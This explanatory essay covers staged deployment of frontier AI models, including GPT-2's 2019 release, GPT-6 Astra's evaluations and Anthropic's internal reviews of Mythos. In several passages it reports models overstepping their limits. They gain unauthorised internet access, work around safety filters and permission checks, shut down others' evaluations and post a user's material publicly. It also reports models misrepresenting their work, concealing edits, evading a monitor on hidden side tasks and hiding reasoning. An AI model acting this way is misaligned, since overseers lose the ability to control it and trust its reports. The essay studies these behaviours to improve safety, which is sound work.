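# Staged deployment of large AI models and how developers can show they are reliable before release

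## How large AI models reach their users

Staged deployment means putting an AI model into use in steps. Each step gives the model more users, more capability or more freedom to act, and begins only after a review of the previous step. The alternative is to release the model to everyone at once. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, both restricted some access to the strongest models they released in September 2026. Their reasons have a lot to do with how such models are made.

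### What a model is

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data, whereas ordinary software follows instructions that somebody wrote. Its core is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how training sets these weights. The network produces an output, and when the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the network's performance. After enough rounds of training on very large amounts of text, images or audio, the network responds to patterns that nobody programmed into it. A general-purpose model can then summarise a contract, write code or answer a chemistry question. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Building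 a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The developer chooses the training data and decides what counts as a good output, but does not set each weight individually. Nobody can yet read a finished set of weights and predict in general what the model will do. A programmer can find the faulty line in a payroll program that miscalculates a tax, but a model that gives worse medical advice to people who write in a certain tone has no such line. After the first round of training, developers train the model further toward the behavior they want. These later rounds also rely on examples and rewards, so they shift the model's tendencies but guarantee very little.

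Testing can show only part of how a model will behave in use, because testers try a finite list of inputs and users can type anything. Bengio and colleagues report that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. They use the term "evaluation gap" for the weak relationship between a model's results in tests before deployment and its usefulness or risk in real work.

### One model's route to release

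OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is a good example because the company published a fair amount about the weeks before its launch. The steps overlapped in practice.

Training came first. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it tightened isolation and monitoring, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The pause followed an earlier test of hacking skill in which AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

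OpenAI also had to evaluate Astra's capabilities. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including dangerous tasks, under stated conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one with 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Thirty-six human experts averaged 22.1%, and Astra scored 55.78%. In another evaluation, specialists gave Astra a goal and the source code of a widely used, well-defended web browser, but contributed no ideas of their own. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours. The specialists found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked for an attack on the official release, which took Astra another 12 hours.

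Astra was trained to refuse some dangerous questions, which can lower its score even when it knows the answers. On a set of 60 questions about the hands-on knowledge behind biological weapons, it scored 63.33%, below the expert baseline of 80%. Counting every refusal as correct raised the score to 90%, so whether Astra beat the baseline depended on how the testers treated refusals. OpenAI also calls its evaluations a lower bound, since better prompting, further training or longer runs might reveal more capability. A capability evaluation therefore gives strong evidence of what a model can do but much weaker evidence of what it can't.

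In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers act as attackers. Much of this work is searching for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its own refusals. On one fixed set of hacking-related jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement, because the attacks were designed to beat earlier models. Four private firms also attacked Astra together with its protections, and none found a jailbreak that met the criteria for severity. OpenAI found new jailbreaks in its own searches, which could use the model's private reasoning and the internal safety policies, and added countermeasures. It expects any model of this type to have some jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request.

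That expectation is the reason for adding safeguards outside the model. A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harm from a model in use. For Astra, a fast classifier scans conversations for dangerous biology or hacking, and passes what it flags to a slower model that can block the answer. Other systems look for suspicious patterns across an account. A separate monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions for steps the user never authorised, because OpenAI was preparing for Astra to overstep as well as for people to misuse it. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI warned customers that the checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including defending computer systems.

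OpenAI's staff used the model before anyone outside the company did. Internal use is the deployment of a model to the developer's own staff and systems, before or without any release. It carries risk because a model that can break into well-defended software can also do so from inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "blocking" alignment evaluation before internal use, meaning that staff could not use the model until it had passed tests of whether it stays within the limits its makers set. OpenAI restricted use at first, then made the model more widely available inside the company. What staff learned shaped the monitor that OpenAI later ran on outside customers.

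In the last step, an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI then released Astra to "a limited set of organizations" and planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users and software developers "over the coming days" (OpenAI, quoted in Willison, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The second stage amounts to a general release, which is release to any customer who accepts the ordinary terms. It excluded advanced hacking work, which OpenAI planned to open first to a small group of testers and then, through a programme named Daybreak Blue, to a wider set of defenders.

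### The papers that go with a release

Most of what outsiders know about these steps comes from system cards, the reports developers publish on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. These cards have grown long, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. It covers topics ranging from weapons knowledge to how the models respond when a user mentions self-harm. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and brought in outside testers for some.

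A card can also change after launch. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised the section on alignment to stress that seeing no failures in its tests does not establish reliability in other settings. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because the original test had been set up incorrectly. These corrections suggest good record-keeping, but they came too late for anyone who had decided to adopt Astra based on the first version.

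A frontier safety framework, by contrast, is a policy that a developer publishes before the model exists. It links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the policies set conditions for halting a planned deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Astra, because of its hacking ability, was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical, so the company's own rules required the controls on its internal use.

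Companies began publishing these policies voluntarily. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. However, developers largely set the thresholds themselves, and they initially judge whether a model has crossed one.

### Hosted models and open-weight models

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to AI models, from models available only inside the company to models published with all their components. For most purposes, the most important distinction is whether the model runs on the developer's computers or someone else's, because how much the developer can do after release depends on it.

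A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls. Users send requests over the internet and get answers back. The developer can watch for misuse, limit how much anyone uses, cut off an account, swap in a repaired version or switch the whole thing off. Astra and the Claude models are hosted. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the weights, anyone can download, run and alter. (OpenAI's GPT-2, which the company released in four sizes over nine months in 2019, ended up on this side of the line.)

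Open weights let researchers study a model directly and let people with little money build on it without a large company's permission. Solaiman points out that keeping models closed concentrates power in the few firms able to build them and makes independent scrutiny harder. But users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and run it where nobody is monitoring, and, as Bengio and colleagues note, the developer cannot recall it. Many of the remedies for a fault discovered after release therefore work only for hosted models.

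### Why one fault travels far

Ten thousand copies of a model have the same weights and therefore the same weaknesses, unlike ten accountants, who each make different mistakes. If someone finds a phrase that defeats one copy, it will probably defeat the rest.

The copies also run inside many products. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a model from the systems that contain it. ChatGPT is a system, and the GPT model is one of its components. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable 5.1 is for general use, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. A third product, which scans customers' code for security holes, also runs on Mythos 5.1. Outside companies add their own software on top of the models. The design-software firm Canva was among the early users of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra,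 as Mitchell (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra for paid ChatGPT users*.

Developers already use test results from one product to predict how another product built on the same model will behave. For the previous generation, Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5 misbehaved and expected Fable 5 to be similar because the underlying model was the same. Finding a fault in one product is just as good a reason to expect it in the other. But each product adds different instructions and filters to the model, so a fault that shows in one may stay hidden in another.

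Even a rare fault can occur many times when a model is widely used. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, based on evidence from before December 2025. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, usually to finish the task it had been given. A fault that occurred in exactly 0.01% of outputs would appear ten thousand times in a hundred million outputs, but a test of a few hundred tasks would most likely miss it. Because users of a hosted model share the same model, they also benefit from a repair about as fast as the fault reached them, provided somebody has noticed the fault.

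### Three kinds of harm

A release can cause three kinds of harm, and Bengio and colleagues classify the risks of general-purpose AI in much the same way.

One risk is deliberate misuse, in which a person uses a model to do damage. Criminals already use AI systems to produce material for scams and blackmail. Red-teamers can imitate such people before release, at least those whose methods they can imagine. The danger depends heavily on who gets access.

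Another risk is unintended behaviour, in which the model causes harm the user did not intend. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces full of ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Even with a standing rule about when to ask the user first, Astra made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 4.3%, compared with 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests were designed to provoke mistakes, so the rate should be lower in ordinary use. But the risk grows as people allow a model to do more without asking.

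The remaining kind is social effects that appear only at scale. Tens of millions of people now use AI companion apps, and a small share of them show signs of growing lonelier and seeing less of other people. A tester may find nothing wrong in any single conversation. Such a pattern takes many users and a long time to show, and a laboratory has neither before release.

Developers therefore have to work out how to release a finished model in stages, so that they can learn from early users before later ones get access. They also need a way to detect unforeseen harm and, if possible, reverse it. Finally, they need a way to show outsiders that they do both well, because otherwise nobody else would be judging their work.

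## The argument for releasing in stages

A developer that releases a model in stages pays a definite price for an uncertain benefit. Most customers wait for a product that already works, and the early users may find nothing wrong with it. The argument for doing it anyway has five premises:

1. Developers cannot find some of a model's harmful properties before real use.
2. Limited use reveals some of those properties.
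3. The harm from a fault grows with the number of users and with the time the fault persists.
4. Developers can correct a fault that they find early.
5. The time gained is worth its cost.

The expected benefit of releasing in stages depends on the chance that a serious fault has survived testing, the chance that the first stage reveals it, and the share of the harm that a repair at that point would prevent. If these were, for illustration, 20%, 50% and 80%, staging would prevent an expected 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 8%, of the harm the fault would have done in a full release. That would hardly justify a month's delay if the fault is a tendency to give slightly wrong recipes, but it would justify a much longer delay if the fault helps somebody start an epidemic.

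A stage can be useful even when it reveals nothing, because people can use the time to prepare. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, says that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 is a language model that continues a prompt with coherent paragraphs of text. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but held back the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the release schedule, with each model's size stated as its number of parameters, or weights.

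| Month in 2019 | Size released | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, for building detectors |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report and the code of a detector |

Between stages, OpenAI worked with four outside institutions. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Texas worked on detecting the model's output statistically, and the University of Oregon worked on measuring the model's biases. OpenAI's staff built detectors and watched websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation.

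Meanwhile, Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish his copy, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that this could be done. OpenAI conceded that, with the smaller models already public, motivated people could reproduce the largest one even if the company did not release it.

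In November 2019 OpenAI published the full model, citing minimal evidence of misuse, the useful things people had done with the smaller versions, and what it had learned from its partners. We can't tell whether staging prevented harm or the concern was a false alarm, because there was no immediate release to compare it with. The closest comparison is the Brown model, a similar model that was already public. Even with that model available, OpenAI saw no significant move toward misuse. This somewhat favours the false alarm explanation, although OpenAI's monitoring was unlikely to catch a skilled group working in private. GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence that staging prevents harm, but better evidence about what developers can learn from a stage.

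### What testing misses

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016, is a standard example of a fault that appeared only in use. Trolls fed it offensive phrases, it began to tweet offensive things itself, and Microsoft removed it and apologised. A sceptic can fairly reply that a few people hired to provoke it would have found the same fault in an afternoon, so the case may only show that Microsoft tested too little.

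The argument for releasing in stages is stronger for harms that depend on what other people build. After the first release of GPT-2, programmers connected the model to Reddit and Discord, discussion platforms where, as Solaiman and colleagues point out, many malicious groups also organise. Someone else built a tool that used it to answer medical questions. Longer testing before release would not have covered these products, because they didn't exist yet.

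Some harms depend on how people react to a model's output, and developers can learn about some of these before release. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell showed GPT-2's news stories to survey participants. Many of those who noticed an inaccuracy explained it away and rated the story credible because it was plausible. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this, but a survey does not require a public release. A developer that gives researchers access and pays attention to their findings can therefore learn some things early that seem to require real use.

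So the claim that developers "cannot" find problems before release is too strong for many of those problems. The argument needs only the weaker premise that, in practice, developers will not find them all. OpenAI conceded this when it revised the system card for GPT-6 Astra.

### What limited use reveals

A developer can limit a trial by giving everyone a weaker model or by giving a few people the full one. GPT-2's public stages used weaker models, whereas the first stage of Astra's release limited who could use the model.

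Trials of a weaker model tend to understate the risks of a stronger one. In the Cornell studies, readers found hand-picked fake stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. Stories from the two larger versions scored around 75%, close to real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI's simplest detector was 88% accurate at telling the smallest model's text from human writing, but only 74% accurate on the largest model's text (guessing would score 50%). Detectors that OpenAI trained on the smaller models' text also did worse on the larger models' text, so defences built around the February model would have been less effective against the November one.

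OpenAI knew all this before November because its staff and partners had access to the larger models, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. The most useful evidence about the full model came from a few chosen users, while the public stages mostly showed how people would use a weaker model.

The evidence on misuse was weaker. OpenAI found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but few seemed to understand the technology, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI attributed the initial interest to press coverage. It saw people discussing spam and phishing but found no sign of anyone writing code for either. This is reasonable evidence about amateurs, but state-backed groups and organised criminals do not usually plan on public forums, and OpenAI said it could not rule out that they were active.

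Choosing who gets early access creates other blind spots. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* warns that a staged release may not reveal every use, and proposes that a neutral third party choose the early users. A company choosing alone may pick customers it already knows, who resemble one another. The same survey notes that testers may withhold unflattering results for fear of losing their access. A small group may also not use the model enough for a rare fault to appear.

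### Users, time and harm

Releasing a model in stages can reduce the harm from accidents by exposing faults while the model has few users. A fault that injures one user in a million each day would injure 100 people a day among 100 million users, or about 2,100 people in total if the developer needs three weeks to notice and repair it. Among 100,000 users, the same fault would injure one person every ten days, or about three in a 30-day stage. Staging prevents nearly all of the harm if those three injuries lead to a repair, but only delays it by a month if nobody connects them to the model.

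The harm from deliberate misuse depends more on who the early users are than on how many there are, because one capable attacker can do more damage than a million ordinary users. Limiting numbers without checking anyone therefore gives weak protection, since attackers have a reason to join an open waiting list early. A release to ten thousand customers whom the developer has checked may be quite safe.

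Social effects are another difficulty, because a small stage may never reach the scale at which they appear. The stage then limits exposure while it lasts but gives no warning of these effects, and the developer widens access with more confidence than is justified. In that case the third premise is true but doesn't help much, because the second is false.

### Whether early discovery allows a repair

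Microsoft could switch Tay off because Tay ran on Microsoft's systems. OpenAI could not do this with GPT-2, because anyone who had downloaded the 355-million-parameter version could keep it. If the partners had found something alarming in July, OpenAI could have withheld the two larger models but could not have recalled the two it had already released.

Releasing GPT-2 in stages also helped other people defend themselves. A later detector identified text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. OpenAI published the code, while acknowledging that people who wanted to evade detection could study it too. Evasion was already feasible. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, as someone writing fake reviews might, the accuracy of its simple detector fell to 76%.

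A developer can also lose control of the release schedule. In 2022, Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, intending to publish the weights later. Solaiman reports that someone leaked them after 12 days, so the company could no longer stop before that irreversible step. The case for staging is therefore much stronger for hosted models, and even there it depends on how well the developer guards the weights.

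### What waiting costs

The remaining premise, that the extra time justifies the harm caused by delay, is the most disputed. Some of that harm falls on patients. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, slowing AI development means some patients will die who could have been saved. Amodei accepts this and still argues for slowing down, so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

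Releasing a model in stages harms patients less than slowing the whole field of AI would, because the model is already in use during the first stage. A hospital laboratory with early access loses nothing, but staging does hold back people outside the first group who would have found a good use that nobody selecting the group had thought of.

People who protect computer systems have a more direct complaint, which is that they need to know what attackers will soon be able to do, and a model that finds security holes can help them close the holes first. A similar dispute arose in 2019, when researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute built GROVER, a model that wrote fake news, and found that it could also recognise its own output with 92% accuracy. They concluded that releasing large generators helps defenders. OpenAI's results partly contradicted them, since its best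 detector came from a different kind of model that did not generate text. Whether defenders need the dangerous model itself or could manage with something safer probably varies by case. Where they do need it, a developer can give them access in the first stage, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for selected defenders.

A company that waits to release a model loses sales and may lose customers to a rival that doesn't wait. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support international tools for setting the pace, which suggests they did not expect companies to manage it by themselves.

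### How long a head start lasts

Until someone else offers a comparable model, a developer's decisions largely determine who can use the new capability. Once a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, attackers can use that model instead, and the first developer's remaining release stages protect people only from faults specific to its own model.

These head starts are short. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A three-month stage could use up an American company's entire lead over its nearest competitor. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years, so a single company is least able to wait for research on the harms that take longest to study.

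How worrying this is depends partly on how much safety work remains. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to restrain China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), a member of the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks the precautions that matter would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so getting the risk very low probably requires an agreement with China. They could both be right, because making sure a superhuman system stays under control is a very different job from checking a chatbot for bad medical advice.

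### How far the field moves during a stage

One rough way to measure what a stage costs in competitive position is METR's "time horizon". It is the length of task, counted in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Over *t* months they therefore grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6):

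- 30 days, or about one month: 2^(1/3.6) ≈ 1.2
- three months: 2^(3/3.6) ≈ 1.8
- nine months, the length of GPT-2's release: 2^(9/3.6) ≈ 5.7

If the best models can do ten-hour tasks when a stage begins, they can do 12-hour tasks after 30 days and 18-hour tasks after three months. By this measure, a one-month stage sets a developer back only a little. If the stage lasted nine months, the best models could do tasks of about 57 hours by the time the developer's model reached its last users, and few people would still want it.

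The trend seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizon of any one model is much less certain. Even after METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the upper bound for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, and METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. A month's growth of 1.2 times would be too small to distinguish from that uncertainty.

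Equal proportional increases in an AI model's time horizon don't necessarily represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons projected from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google, using a stricter standard of 80% success. The projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, a task without a checkable answer, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue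 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A developer could measure the horizon perfectly and still learn little about how dangerous a model is. The horizon is based mostly on software work, so it doesn't directly measure a model's knowledge of viruses. It also doesn't measure whether the model refuses dangerous requests or oversteps its instructions, or how many people have access to it. Danger may also jump while the horizon grows smoothly. If an attack takes ten steps, a model that can do nine might be only a nuisance, but a slight improvement that lets it do all ten might make it a weapon. A stage in which the horizon grows by a factor of 1.2 might or might not include that improvement.

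### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

In November 2026, Amodei announced several delays that Anthropic was adopting out of caution. The company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest round of training, by at least six weeks, to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on making later models more capable.

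These delays act at different points. The pause on general release is ordinary staging, in which the public waits for better safeguards. The 14-day wait is a stage inside the company, meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next. The pretraining delay comes before there is a new model to stage. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and that the company mainly wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security around its model weights.

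He also called six weeks "very substantial" for a company in such a close race. But the AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

The estimate of two or three days covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive. It is a good reason to doubt that the world has gained six weeks to prepare, but the delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic spends it making its weights harder to steal, even if those capabilities arrive on the same day as before. Theft of the weights would end the head start at once, as the leak of Stable Diffusion did.

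In the same modelling, the 14-day wait has a larger effect if the company keeps it up as AI takes over more of the research. It would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waiting would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It estimates a delay of 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for the 60-day minimum that Amodei wants US law to require. The delays add up over successive models but stay modest because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the same model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

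Amodei had argued in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and 37 days is much shorter than that. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who thinks the field should stop altogether, compared the offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026).

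The announcement met with suspicion as well as disappointment. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's paragraph on the forum LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether Anthropic had merely finished a round of pretraining and would now use its computers for later training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is a sacrifice and harder to fake. A third expected an employee to speak up if the delay were a sham, but nobody in the thread could check whether it was. The delays also end in different ways. The 14-day wait ends on a fixed date, whatever Anthropic's staff have learned by then, while the pause on general release lasts until somebody decides the filters have improved enough.

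## What a stage is, and what permits the next one

A stage is a period in which a developer puts a model to use under some limit to find out whether it can safely relax that limit. A waiting period, such as Anthropic's 14 days before research use, ends on a set date, whereas a gate is a written condition that must be met before the next stage begins. A named person or body decides whether the condition has been met. If the evidence falls short, the next stage doesn't begin, however long the current one has lasted.

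### What a stage can limit

The most familiar limit is the number of users. Gipiškis and colleagues describe a version in which a developer starts with a small group it has selected and gradually widens it. The model is hosted in the early steps, so the developer can still repair or withdraw it.

A developer can also send a small percentage of requests to the new version while the old version answers the rest, which engineers call a canary deployment. If the developer chooses the requests at random, the two groups should be alike, so a higher rate of complaints about the new version probably comes from the version itself. This comparison doesn't work if only volunteers or favoured customers get the new version, because they may differ from other users.

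*Towards enterprise-ready AI deployments* (Muthusamy, Slominski and Ishakian, 2019) suggests refinements for AI models used in business that attach a confidence score to each output. A business could start by using only the new model's most confident outputs, then lower the threshold as results came in. In doubtful cases, it could fall back on the old model or a human. The threshold is hard to apply to chatbots because their answers to open questions have no comparably simple score, but developers of large models do use the fallback.

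Anthropic did so in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5 but stricter safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks.

A developer can also limit what the model may do by switching off features, permitting only certain uses, or restricting its autonomy, for example by letting it draft an email but not send it. Anthropic urged the first outside organisations to receive Claude Mythos Preview not to use it where its reckless actions could do harm that is hard to reverse. This also limited autonomy, but only weakly, because it depended on the customers following advice.

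OpenAI limited model size with GPT-2, releasing weaker versions before stronger ones. The remaining limit is access to the weights. Gipiškis and colleagues describe developers who first offer a hosted model, use that period to look for dangerous capabilities, and publish the weights only if they are confident that the model poses minimal risk to society. A developer can tighten any of the other limits again if problems appear, but it cannot take back published weights, so publishing them should have the strictest condition.

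It helps to change one limit at a time. If a developer admits ten times as many users and loosens its filters on the same day, and reports of harm then rise twentyfold, it will struggle to tell which change was responsible.

### Stages and previews

Companies also give a few customers early access to win publicity or collect testimonials, and from outside this can look like a stage. Solaiman defines staged release partly by its purpose, which is to use the time between stages for work that reduces risk, such as watching for malicious users and researching possible harms. Solaiman also defines the stages as unfolding over a predetermined amount of time, which is less satisfactory because that time can pass without anyone learning anything.

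A developer needs a question that a trial can answer, such as whether the model stays within its permissions during tasks that last several hours. "Is the model safe?" is too vague. The trial also needs a minimum amount of use, because if customers hardly use the model, few problems will appear even if it is unreliable. The developer should set the criteria for moving to the next stage before the results come in, because after a month of satisfied customers everyone involved will be tempted to fit the criteria to the results.

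Finally, the company has to be able to stop the release after a stage. If it has already announced the date of general release, early access is closer to a preview than a stage. OpenAI's first release of GPT-6 Astra was somewhat like a preview, because the company planned from the start to open the model to paying customers within days, though it could still have cancelled that plan.

It is difficult to write good conditions for moving to the next stage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists capability thresholds and the argument a developer should be able to make at each. A model reaches one threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The developer should then make a strong argument that using the model or stealing its weights will not make individuals and small teams significantly more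 likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic recommends these standards for the whole industry and does not promise to follow them if other developers don't.

The policy doesn't specify which evaluations would be sufficient, because Anthropic "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail". It acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. A numerical threshold, such as fewer than ten serious incidents in a million conversations, is easier to check but may measure the wrong thing. A developer could reasonably combine the two, always blocking release if a model misses the threshold and still requiring a risk assessment if it meets it.

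### Why internal use comes first

A developer's own staff are the natural first users because the developer can see what they do with the model. Anthropic says it has far less ability to monitor its models at other organisations than inside the company. Staff can also report odd behaviour directly to the people who trained the model.

But internal use is also dangerous. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for models that have wide access to sensitive systems and enough skill at subterfuge to commit serious sabotage. In the near term, the company expects this threshold to apply mostly to models used extensively inside major AI companies. Such a model could influence how its successors are trained and the evidence about their safety, in which case developers would be using bad evidence for every later decision to move to the next stage.

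Internal use can be the last stage as well as the first. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic has built a model more capable than Mythos 5. *Anthropic Risk Report*, on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, says the company will keep this model for internal use only. If a developer reviewed models only before release, it would never review a model like this.

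Harm can occur even before internal use, while a developer is still testing a model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic explains that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but an error in the set-up had connected it to the open internet. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, which is standard in such tests. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately connected it.

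Anthropic later raised its risk estimate from "very low" to "low" for a catastrophe caused by a misbehaving model, citing its uncertainty after these disclosures. A developer therefore has to check that its test environment is isolated before treating testing as the safe part of the process.

### The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to let its staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. It added a step for Claude Mythos Preview because training had shown such a large jump in capability that Anthropic worried about the damage the model could do from inside the company's systems. Anthropic later decided not to release the model to the public.

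For 24 hours, Anthropic kept the model out of agentic tools such as Claude Code, in which a model writes and runs software with little supervision. Only a small group of testers could use it. Meanwhile, staff from the alignment, security and interpretability teams (interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. In one, an automated system put the model through many simulated situations, then repeated them while suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test. In another, the teams replayed a week of real coding requests from staff to see how the model would have handled them. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. The teams combined their findings into one recommendation, which research leadership reviewed before lifting the block.

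The team found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and recommended going ahead. The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure. In one case, when its instructions were malicious, it told the user about them instead of following them.

Some results were less comforting. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor flagging it. It could also do more reasoning without writing it down, so its written reasoning was a less complete guide to what it might be planning. It sometimes misrepresented its work by claiming steps it had not taken or submitting proofs it knew were wrong.

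Wide internal use began on 24 February 2026, and worse behaviour followed. When a researcher asked an early version to end one evaluation, it shut down everyone's similar evaluations. An early version also posted an internal user's material on a public web page against that user's wishes. In a few cases the model concealed what it had done, once by keeping its unauthorised edits out of the change history. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. The company admits it did not know how risky those versions were when it first deployed them internally, and that the 24-hour review had caught none of the most worrying behaviour.

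The company's explanation is that its automated tester cannot easily simulate very long working sessions, where the problems mostly occurred. The worst behaviour was also rare, so finding it would have taken a great many transcripts. A small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of real work, and a one-day deadline encouraged them to look for obvious failures.

The review had most of what a real stage needs: a clear question, a limited group, a gate and the possibility of refusal. But it didn't require a minimum amount of use. The window lasted 24 hours regardless of how much long-running work the testers had observed. Anthropic still considers the review worthwhile and intends to repeat it, with dry runs beforehand and more tests inside the tools that staff actually use.

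### How rare a fault a stage can reveal

Some simple probability shows how much use is enough. Suppose a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, and each conversation is independent of the others. The chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* conversations all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the fault occurs at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

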